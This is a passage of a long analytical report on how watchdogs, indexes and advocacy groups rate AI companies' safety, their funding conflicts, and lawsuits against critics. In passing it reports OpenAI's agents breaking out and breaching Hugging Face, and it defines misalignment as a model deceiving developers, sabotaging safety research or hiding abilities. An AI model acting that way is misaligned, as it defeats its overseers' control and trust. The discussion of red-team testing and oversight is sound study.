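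A log of changes is easier to verify than a grade, because a reader can compare the old and new versions of a policy. But it is a poor basis for ranking companies, because a company with no safety policy has none to violate and one that makes many precise promises gives critics more to find. A company can also avoid future violations by deleting a promise, so the tracker needs to record changes as well as breaches. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds that companies write the standards critics grade them against, and that most of these standards are inadequate.

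### How the AI Safety Index turns documents into grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on what they ought to have, even where they have promised nothing. The institute is a nonprofit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the July 2026 edition, it collected company documents, test results and news reports up to June 3, and sent nine companies a 35-question survey. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best.

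An A counts as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0. The institute averages the experts' grades within each area and then averages the six areas. In this table, "existential safety" means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. "Safety frameworks" are the documents in which companies describe which dangers they test for and what they will do about them.

| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
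|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | B- | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | D- | F | F |

The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its table. The C is consistent with the other scores, which all follow the rule that a C+ requires at least 2.3. OpenAI fell 0.02 short. If five experts graded each area, OpenAI received 30 grades, and raising any two of them by one step would have closed the gap. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so its apparent decline could come from two small changes of opinion. Between editions, the institute also added an expert to the panel and two indicators, on safety incidents and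 military use.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts agreed. An average of 2.0 could come from five C's or from two A's, two F's and a C. The experts could also weigh the indicators within an area as they liked, and the institute concedes that this freedom is in tension with consistency. Publishing the range of grades for each company, without naming the experts, would show which scores reflect a consensus.

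Companies usually lose points for not disclosing information. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F because they have published no safety framework. Z.ai and Alibaba haven't published one either, but the experts graded them slightly higher because they have dedicated safety teams. In governance, Alibaba got a D- despite a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower, while DeepSeek got an F with no such case on record. Some experts found too little information to evaluate DeepSeek, and others noted that it had no reported incidents.

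Penalizing silence makes sense because companies would otherwise gain by hiding bad news. But the resulting grade partly measures disclosure, so it will mislead readers who treat it as a measure of danger. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

A company can therefore raise its score by publishing more, even if its products stay the same. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's survey. For the first time since the Index began, xAI did not answer, and it missed a passing grade by 0.05. Raising the grade in one of the six areas by one step adds 0.05 to the overall score (0.3 divided by six), so answering the survey might have raised xAI's F to a D-. Answering would not have fixed the safeguards on Grok, whose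 "nudified" images helped earn xAI an F for current harms.

Disclosure does not explain the whole ranking, however. The order would be the same without the information-sharing grades, with Anthropic scoring about 2.5, OpenAI 2.2 and Google DeepMind 1.8. Published documents are also useful in themselves, because outsiders can't check a company against instructions or policies they haven't seen.

The institute chose the indicators, and a few measure agreement with a cause. For example, companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company that rejects that policy has broken no promise. The institute says it picked experts without conflicts of interest, but some are campaigners. Sneha Revanur, for instance, is the president of Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. In February, Encode's general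 counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's account of its own commitments.

### Did OpenAI break California's new law?

That dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026. OpenAI rates its models' risks under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that this was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes what followed.

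OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for models with high cybersecurity risk. A misaligned model works against its developers, for example by deceiving them, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT‑5.3‑Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report released with the model, that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

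Before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, this would have been a dispute about a voluntary policy. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for violations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. By The Midas Project's account, OpenAI violated its framework, and the sentence in the system card could also violate the ban on misleading statements.

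OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs the misalignment safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

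The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had ranked first in global tests of autonomous work, so the company could not be sure the new one lacked that ability. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

The Midas Project's argument about timing is stronger than its argument about autonomy. SB 53 lets a company change its framework, so OpenAI could have avoided a dispute by publishing its preferred reading before it released the model. A safety rule offers little protection if the company can decide what it means on the day it would apply. On autonomy, topping a ranking shows only that a model is better than its rivals, and nobody has defined the threshold it would have to cross.

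OpenAI was also more cautious about uncertainty over cybersecurity than over autonomy. It treated the model as "high" for cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but treated it as below the threshold for autonomy without a definitive test. The system card advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks", although it also describes a user steering the work, which is short of full independence.

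None of this establishes that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous. Fortune (2026) lists the protections OpenAI did announce, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced abilities. These mostly guard against people misusing the model, whereas the disputed safeguards guard against harmful behavior by the model itself. Even if the disputed safeguards were missing, their absence may not have caused any harm.

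Bonta's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the allegation is public. Bonta later announced an investigation of OpenAI, but Mission Local reports that it concerns the breach of Hugging Face by the company's agents. After that breach, experts told Fortune (2026) that they doubted whether the company had properly implemented misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The Midas Project's choice of subject therefore looks well judged, but whether the February release broke the law still depends on the wording of the framework at the time.

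SB 53 may also unintentionally encourage companies to promise less, because it holds them to whatever they promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, described the law's standard as little more than choosing a voluntary plan and being honest about it. The Future of Life Institute found that companies' frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds, without which violations are hard to prove.

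### Anthropic's pause and the November statement

Anthropic has built more of its reputation on safety promises than its competitors have. In February 2026 it issued a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that governs how it develops and releases models. Earlier versions had committed it to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. The Future of Life Institute's experts say that under the new version Anthropic will only consider a pause, and that its decision will depend partly on what competitors are doing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy contains no checkpoint a model has to pass before release.

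Anthropic argues in the policy that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on without strong protections. The argument works if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it and if its pause would not persuade them to slow down. The second condition is weaker. The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their commitments to pause, and its experts blame Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks generally. If every leading company waits for the others to pause, none will, even if all would prefer to pause together.

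Anthropic and OpenAI have both since endorsed the option of a joint pause, provided that well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. No company would then have to stop first, but the institute points out that neither proposal defines what would trigger a pause or who would judge that it had begun. Critics therefore cannot yet test either company against its proposal.

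The change in policy was one of the grounds for *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The statement accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first", and of using safety branding to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

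The statement is a public judgment rather than a test, because it does not define a safe AI company, set a threshold or compare Anthropic with anyone else. The signers probably don't share a definition, since some want to halt AI development and others want to speed it up. More than a thousand signatures show that many people object to Anthropic's conduct, but they add no evidence about its products.

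Anthropic did weaken its commitment to pause. The statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is more doubtful, because Mowshowitz found that the new policy explains more explicitly than before that Anthropic will keep up with its competitors. The AI Safety Index gives some reason to doubt the charge of self-serving lobbying, because its experts rated Anthropic's engagement with policy as generally positive, although their evidence stopped in early June.

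The people behind these assessments overlap. Three leaders of the Future of Life Institute signed the statement, as did Johnston and David Krueger, one of the seven experts who had graded Anthropic for the Index. The Index also uses safety benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic can rank first and still be unsafe, because the highest grade was a C+. But because of the overlap, a poor grade, a tracker entry and a hostile statement are not three independent opinions.

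### Changes to policies and releases

Companies have rewritten many of the documents that critics grade, but the changes can seldom be traced to a grade. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks before the July edition of the Index. The institute notes that deadlines under American and European laws were approaching, and these shared deadlines explain the simultaneous changes better than a scorecard does. Meta's framework had become more detailed, and the company rose from sixth place to fourth. The experts also saw a shift in Meta's attitude to advanced AI after its leadership changed.

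Companies moved away from the promise the experts cared about most. In July the institute urged Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause, and in November the statement's organizers were still citing the loss of that commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read the Index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

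OpenAI responded publicly to The Midas Project's allegation and admitted that its own wording was ambiguous, but Nolan reports no change to the release. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules later in 2026, which The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* attributes to the breakout by OpenAI's own agents. The company also asked California for stronger rules, including independent audits, which critics had wanted for years. The breach is enough to explain both steps, though the earlier allegation had at least identified which safeguards needed attention.

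The report card can't have prompted Christiano's appointment, because it came out afterward, and the agreement's deadline would have required someone to be appointed anyway. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that Anthropic's share sale went ahead the day after the November statement and raised more than $81 billion, the most any company had ever raised by going public. Investors had little time to react to the statement and may have cared more about Anthropic's growth than its pledges, so the sale is only weak evidence about whether such criticism can affect a company over a longer period.

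## Who pays the critics, and who competes with their targets

Critics of AI companies have financial interests too. They may take money from the company they test, from its competitors, or from donors who want a particular law, and they may earn more when their findings attract attention. Money from the tested company gives critics a reason to be lenient, while the other interests mostly give them reasons to be harsh. Dan O'Dowd, who campaigns against Tesla's software and sells his own software to other carmakers, has a competitor's interest. Common Sense Media, whose testing arm rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", has all four kinds of interest.

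### Common Sense Media's money

Common Sense Media rates films, games and apps for parents, writes lessons for schools and campaigns for laws. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids* (2025), philanthropy supplies only about half of its revenue. In 2024, 21 business partners contributed about $10 million, just under a third of its revenue. Some of these partners, such as cable companies, license its reviews, so part of its income depends on how many people read and trust those reviews.

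OpenAI was one of the 21, and Common Sense Media declined to say how much OpenAI paid. An equal share would have been about $480,000, but nothing indicates that the shares were equal. The two had announced their first partnership in January 2024. According to Common Sense Media (2024), they would write guidance for families and use Common Sense's ratings to select family-friendly GPTs (customized versions of ChatGPT). OpenAI was therefore using the ratings to recommend products in its own store.

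In May 2026 Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute with an annual budget of $20 million, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI* names three industry-related funders of the institute, Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that controls OpenAI), alongside financiers and family foundations. The list gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell whether the institute could easily do without any one of them.

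The organization also has a smaller financial interest in educational technology, which its critics rarely mention. Its for-profit subsidiary has invested up to $250,000 in each of about ten companies in the field, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. If any of those companies sells tutoring software, it competes with ChatGPT's Study mode, which the institute has criticized.

Under its rules, the Youth AI Safety Institute asks a company for information before testing and goes ahead whether or not the company answers. It shows the company its findings before publication and considers corrections of fact, but does not let companies approve or edit its work. Its outside advisers can't be current employees or affiliates of funders or partners, according to Common Sense Media (2026). Bruce Reed, Common Sense Media's head of AI, told Hendrix that companies have no say in the tests or in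 what gets published, and that the companies the organization rates yell at it "all the time".

### A ballot measure with OpenAI

In October 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a chatbot bill that Common Sense Media had co-sponsored. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure with new bans on the AI products children could use. OpenAI proposed a rival measure that, according to CalMatters (2026), largely reflected existing law.

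On January 9, 2026, they merged the two. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the joint measure would have required age checks, independent safety audits and alerts to parents when a child showed signs of self-harm. The state attorney general would have enforced it.

Other advocates thought Common Sense Media had conceded too much. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter in which two groups warned that the measure defined protection in terms of "severe harms" and overlooked emotional distress caused by companion chatbots. John Bennett, who leads one of the groups, was also alarmed that Common Sense Media and its chief executive, Jim Steyer, had negotiated with OpenAI alone. Common Sense Media did not directly address the letter's points, but said the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country. In March, EPIC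 (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure because it would limit families' ability to sue.

OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign committee and was its only funder as of April. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a sworn filing from January, gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety". But Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that some people involved with the coalition were surprised to learn who was paying. A public filing does little to inform volunteers and partner groups who have no reason to look it up.

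The filing shows no payment to Common Sense Media. But the alliance gave the organization a wealthy partner in seeking a law it had long wanted, and mandatory audits would increase demand for the kind of testing its institute does. OpenAI gained too. OpenAI (2026) cited its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act" in an August 28 letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1119, a chatbot bill. The institute was testing ChatGPT for Teens at the time.

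Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10. The law requires chatbot operators to alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm, and companies could be liable for failing to act, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

### The rating as evidence of independence

The institute gave ChatGPT for Teens the worst of its five risk levels. It published the rating on October 7, nine days after the tests ended and less than four weeks after Newsom signed the law. Neither the OpenAI Foundation's grant nor the alliance in California prevented the rating, and there is no sign that they delayed it. This is good evidence that OpenAI's money does not protect the company from a bad result.

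The rating can't show that the institute has no bias against OpenAI, whose competitor Anthropic is also a funder. Its published ratings, including those on the Youth AI Safety Institute page of Common Sense's website and its separate assessment of Meta AI, allow a rough comparison:

| Product | Is its maker a listed funder? | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Yes | Moderate |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Yes, through the OpenAI Foundation | Unacceptable |
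| Gemini for schools | No | High |
| Grok | No | Unacceptable |
| Meta AI | No | Unacceptable |

A funder's product got the best rating, but this would happen two times in five even if funding had no effect. Common Sense Media had also assessed Claude before announcing Anthropic's support. Five ratings from different dates and test plans are too few to reveal a bias for or against funders.

A harsh rating can also benefit the critic. Common Sense Media's allies had spent months accusing it of being too close to OpenAI, and a harsh rating would help restore its reputation with them. There is no evidence that this incentive affected the rating, but it is a reason not to treat harshness as proof of independence.

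Any influence from a funder, or from a colleague planning a campaign, would be easiest to hide in the Youth AI Safety Institute's judgments. Its researchers build a new test plan for each product, and the institute describes its ratings as "not the mechanical output of a formula". For a severe harm, the choice between "High" and "Unacceptable" depends on how likely the researchers think the harm is. Someone could sway that choice more easily than the count of answers that named a hotline, so the counts deserve more trust than the rating.

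Reed also told Hendrix in May that the Youth AI Safety Institute was "not going to do advocacy" and would leave that to the rest of Common Sense Media. Five months later the institute did engage in advocacy when it called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company could offer a safe experience, though that demand may be reasonable.

### Meta's tests of its competitors

Meta has tested its rivals' chatbots itself. In June 2026 WIRED reported that hundreds of contractors had opened accounts with false birth dates, posed as under-18s and sent prompts and images to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* summarizes the report. A contracting company called Covalen ran the project, which was known internally as Cannes and was still active on April 21, 2026. One round, finished in August 2025, used more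 than 45,000 prompts, over ten times as many as the institute used to test ChatGPT for Teens.

WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more were about eating disorders, and at least 239 involved sex or romance. In one prompt, a contractor posed as a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills. The contractors copied the chatbots' replies into spreadsheets.

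It is less clear what Meta did with the replies. Meta told WIRED that such benchmarking is a "responsible, industry-standard practice" that helps make its products safe for young people, and that it does not train its models on the results. A Covalen document described the data as useful for "model comparison and compliance". One worker feared that Meta was feeding its rivals' answers into its own systems, but the evidence WIRED reported does not establish this. The same spreadsheet can help a company protect children and show it where a competitor is weak, so Meta's account and its critics' account can both be true, although The Next Web concludes that they can't.

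All three rivals prohibit this kind of testing in their terms. Character.AI said the project had violated its terms, and OpenAI said it was looking into the matter. Google said it had not approved the tests and that its own checks showed Gemini responding in line with its policies. Outsiders can't verify Google's statement without the prompts and answers.

Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the testing group Humane Intelligence, objected to Meta's use of "dummy accounts masquerading as children". But CCDH and the Youth AI Safety Institute also use such accounts, and Humane Intelligence is one of the institute's partners. Chowdhury's other objection, that safety can become a cover for anticompetitive practices, is stronger. The institute shows its findings to the company it tested and publishes them, whereas Meta never told its rivals about the tests. If Meta's contractors found a chatbot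 giving dangerous advice to a suicidal child, Meta did not tell the company that could have fixed it.

### Donors and newspapers

OpenAI has suggested that competitors may be funding some of its critics, and has subpoenaed several advocacy groups. Ann O'Leary, the OpenAI lawyer who later signed the California filing, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that OpenAI could not believe that people in his group "actually care about this". The Midas Project has denied taking money from Elon Musk or other OpenAI competitors.

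Musk, who owns the competing company xAI, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, long before xAI existed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, later gave the institute a much larger sum in cryptocurrency. The July 2026 edition of the institute's AI Safety Index still gave xAI an overall F. CCDH says its income comes from charitable trusts and the public.

Advocacy groups that rely on donors are more likely to be biased by their donors' views on policy than by commercial rivalry. A donor who wants strict regulation has little reason to fund a study that finds existing safeguards adequate. This interest is usually visible because the groups campaign openly. But any bias it causes would affect their findings about the whole industry, so comparing their findings on different companies won't reveal it.

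News publishers can have commercial reasons to favor AI companies and to oppose them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in December 2023 and has since licensed its work to Amazon. The Associated Press has licensed part of its archive to OpenAI since 2023. Both organizations disclose their dealings with OpenAI when they cover the company. These disputes and licenses have had no obvious effect on the reporting discussed here. The Associated Press published CCDH's damaging results about ChatGPT after reviewing the conversations, and The New York Times found that Gemini and Claude also went along with Allan Brooks's delusion. Whether a publisher sues AI companies or licenses work to them, it still gains more readers from a story about a chatbot that endangers someone than from one about a chatbot that behaves well.

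### Why repeating a test isn't enough

A company whose product does badly in a critic's test can object to who funded the critic, and the objection has some merit. Few readers can rerun the test, so they have to trust the people who ran it to some extent, and a financial stake is a reason to trust them less. The usual reply is that if a result can be reproduced, such as a car hitting a test dummy every time, it is valid regardless of who paid for the test.

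That reply is correct about the result of a particular test, but the tester also chose the test. In CCDH's API test for *Fake Friend*, all the harmful answers came from 36 of the 60 prompts. A critic of OpenAI could have published only those 36 and reported a failure rate of 89 percent, while a consultant working for OpenAI could have published only the other 24 and reported zero. Anyone who repeated either test would have gotten the same result. CCDH published all 60 prompts, but a different author would have written a different mix.

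The choice of target can mislead in the same way. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens but did not run the same prompts on Claude or Gemini over the same weeks. Parents who read that ChatGPT is unacceptable may move their children to a product that would have done worse.

Unpublished results are even harder to detect. Suppose five chatbots each fail 30 percent of the time, and a critic runs 60 independent trials on each but publishes only the worst score. That score will average about 37 percent by chance alone. Repeating the published test would probably bring the figure back toward 30, but nobody can repeat the other four tests without knowing they exist. Companies can also publish selectively. Meta, for example, could release its comparison with rivals if it came out well and withhold it otherwise.

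### Remedies

Publishing transcripts lets readers check the scoring and see which prompts produced the failures. CCDH's appendix, for example, reveals the split between its 36 productive prompts and the other 24. But transcripts may contain dangerous instructions, and a company can fix the responses to the published prompts without fixing the underlying fault. A critic can limit both problems by giving the full set to a trusted outside group and publishing a random sample. Neither step would expose a test the critic had kept secret.

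To make a missing product or test obvious, critics need to fix their plans in advance. They could lodge a dated plan with a third party, listing the products, prompts, scoring rules and number of trials, and release it with their results. The Youth AI Safety Institute came close to this in its second round, because it reused prompts it had written before OpenAI launched the teen mode. It could not have reused old prompts to test new features such as Study Hours. Testers often find the worst faults by following up on something unexpected, and a fixed plan still allows this if they report the unplanned trials separately.

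Showing a draft to the company mainly helps catch factual errors. The institute learned about the three-hour delay in ChatGPT's parental controls this way. But a company can also use the time to repair the product, prepare its publicity or press for softer wording. The institute deals with repairs by committing to report any change made before publication. Publishing the company's comments beside the final text would help with pressure over wording, because readers could see what the critic changed and why.

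Outside replication is the most persuasive remedy, especially when the second tester would prefer a different result, as with the Tesla owners who repeated O'Dowd's test. Replication has to happen quickly because products change, and OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing discourages people from trying. The Youth AI Safety Institute plans to release open-source tests that developers can run on their own models, which would make the tests easier to repeat. But it warns that a company can improve its score on such a test without removing the harm.

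A partial replication of *Fake Friend* may already exist. Meta's contractors finished their 45,000-prompt round in the month CCDH published that report. They had tested ChatGPT from accounts set up as if by teenagers, and their project, like the report, covered self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Because Meta has an interest in its rivals looking bad, outsiders would need the full spreadsheets, not a selection, to check whether the failures CCDH found with 60 prompts also appeared across thousands that CCDH did not write.

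## Legal action against critics, and lawsuits built on their findings

A court can force Meta to hand over its contractors' spreadsheets, a power that outsiders lack. New Mexico obtained the messages from Meta's safety staff through discovery, which also lets each side question the other's staff under oath. Some companies have used the same powers against their critics.

The papers in a court file differ greatly in how much they prove. A case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what it hopes to prove. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) over Grok, for example, bases its allegations partly on "information and belief", meaning what the plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would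 break the law, so a ruling either way does not establish what happened. Findings of fact come later, from a judge or jury who has heard the evidence, as in New Mexico's case against Meta. Many cases settle before then.

### X Corp. v. CCDH

X sued CCDH in federal court in San Francisco in July 2023. CCDH had published several reports on hate speech on the platform, including one about ten accounts that Musk had reinstated. X alleged that CCDH had broken X's terms of service by scraping (using software to collect posts in bulk). It also alleged that CCDH had used someone else's login to see X's data at Brandwatch, a company that analyzes social media. X argued that using the login violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and interfered with X's contract with Brandwatch. X sought at least tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

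Judge Charles Breyer threw out the whole case in March 2024, writing, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He struck the contract claims under a California law that lets defendants quickly end meritless suits over speech on public issues.

X's main problem was that it sought the money it lost when advertisers read CCDH's reports and left, rather than the cost of the scraping itself, such as extra load on its servers. A company that wants compensation for the effects of a publication normally has to sue for defamation and prove that the publication was false, which X had not tried to do. The hacking claim failed for a related reason. The CFAA covers technical losses, such as the cost of repairing a computer system, and the data was on Brandwatch's servers, not X's.

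Breyer did not decide whether CCDH's reports were accurate, because X's claims did not require him to. He also did not rule that researchers may scrape X. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Other critics can cite the dismissal, but other judges do not have to follow a trial judge's reasoning.

X did better at the same stage of a Texas case against Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, which it sued in November 2023. Media Matters had used an account that followed extremists and large brands, and had published screenshots of the brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X alleged that the group had manufactured these pairings by choosing whom to follow and reloading the page until they appeared. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2024. The ruling exposed Media Matters to a long and expensive lawsuit, although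 the judge did not find that the test was misleading. AI companies make the same objection to tests that use simulated users, so the case suggests that critics who don't publish their set-up risk a similar lawsuit.

In November 2024 X also changed its terms to set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accesses more than a million in a day. The fixed sum is an attempt to avoid the problem X had before Judge Breyer, because X would not have to prove what it lost. CCDH drew its Grok sample from about 4.6 million images. A researcher who collected that many posts in one day would owe about $69,000 under the new terms, if a court enforced the clause.

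### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can also use a lawsuit to get documents from critics it is not suing. Musk had sued OpenAI over its plan to restructure, and in 2025 OpenAI's lawyers used that case to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticized the plan. A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. In a federal case, lawyers can issue one without asking a judge, and the recipient has to comply or object.

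That October, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, the California safety law that Encode had supported. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said OpenAI had demanded the name of every journalist, congressional office, partner group and former OpenAI employee with whom his group had discussed the restructuring.

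OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case that supported part of his position, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such opposition. That was a fair question to ask Encode, but a list of donors and any messages with Musk would have answered it. Messages about a state safety bill had little to do with who was funding the opposition. OpenAI had even less reason to subpoena The Midas Project, which had taken no part in Musk's case. A watchdog that relies on former employees also has good reason to protect their names. Joshua Achiam, who then led mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

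Calvin said he did not hand over the documents. He also pointed out that the magistrate judge in Musk's case had criticized how OpenAI gathered evidence. That criticism concerned OpenAI's conduct in general and was not a ruling that the subpoenas to nonprofits were improper. The recipients also allege that OpenAI meant to intimidate them. The breadth of the demands supports this allegation, but lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get.

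### The visa action against Imran Ahmed

In December 2025, the US State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans, including Imran Ahmed, CCDH's British founder and chief executive. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of leading efforts to "coerce American platforms to censor, demonetize, and suppress American viewpoints". Ahmed lived in the United States as a permanent resident, with an American wife and child, so he risked deportation. He sued, and on December 25 a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him.

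The stated grounds concerned social media, not tests of chatbots. The announcement came four months after *Fake Friend* and a month before CCDH's estimate of Grok's images, so the estimate can't have prompted it. The dates also don't show that any AI company asked for it. But a threat to deport a group's leader affects all of its work. The dispute was still going on in September 2026, when CCDH said the government was intensifying its efforts to penalize Ahmed, according to Newsroom America. CCDH was still active the next month, when its chief executive testified to the New York City Council about AI safety.

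### Terms of service and the proposed safe harbor

Most critics will never face a subpoena or a deportation order, but many break a product's terms of service, for instance by entering a false date of birth or trying to get around a safeguard.

Until recently, it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fake profiles. A federal judge in Washington held that they would not commit a crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people who are entitled to access information do not violate the law by accessing it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the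 policy covers research on security flaws, and a chatbot's bad advice to a suicidal child may not count as one.

These changes do not stop a company from suing for breach of contract. In a dispute over scraping, the Ninth Circuit held that the analytics company hiQ had probably not violated the CFAA by collecting public LinkedIn profiles, but a lower court later ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

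Companies can also close a tester's account, which is cheaper than suing. Midjourney, an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that it would reproduce scenes from well-known films. A ban can end a study immediately, especially one that must follow the same account for weeks.

Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy for both problems in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who test its product in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for this testing. The second promise is harder to keep because a researcher who asks for dangerous instructions looks much like a criminal who does. They therefore suggest letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers,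 since companies could favor friendly ones, and giving suspended testers a fair way to appeal.

Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic already promised some legal protection to people who report ordinary security holes. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, but that does not cover journalists or campaigners. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting software flaws, published standard wording that companies can use to protect good-faith AI research, and adopted it for its own products.

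A company's safe harbor also could not bind prosecutors or a third party such as Brandwatch. If its reporting rules require a long delay before publication, a campaigner who wants to warn parents now may prefer to go without its protection.

### How much legal risk deters critics

The costs are clearest for organizations that companies have sued. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees in under two years. The group had already laid off staff. Johnston has said that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project after OpenAI's subpoena. Being refused insurance is a serious problem for a small group that publishes accusations against large companies, and it can happen without any court ruling against the group. By contrast, O'Dowd, who owns a software company, responded to Tesla's cease-and-desist letter by pledging more money to his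 campaign.

Evidence about abandoned projects comes mainly from social media research. In November 2023, Reuters reported on a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which represents academics, journalists and campaigners. Researchers who studied X described 30 canceled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had switched to another platform. Many feared a lawsuit. But X had also ended free access to its data that year, and the survey can't separate the effect of the price from that of the fear. People who had lost a project may also have been more likely to respond to the survey.

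Legal pressure evidently did not silence CCDH, which published *Fake Friend*, its count of Grok's images and *Safety Not Found* after X sued it. The last two also appeared after the action against its founder. This is weak evidence about a graduate student or a local reporter with no lawyer, who may drop an idea before telling anyone. Nobody has counted these abandoned tests, and a survey of people who publish audits would miss those who never started. Universities and funders could record the proposals that researchers withdraw on legal advice. If a company adopted a safe harbor, that would also provide a natural test. If outsiders then began to examine its products more often than its competitors', legal risk had probably been holding some of them back.

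### The states' suits against OpenAI

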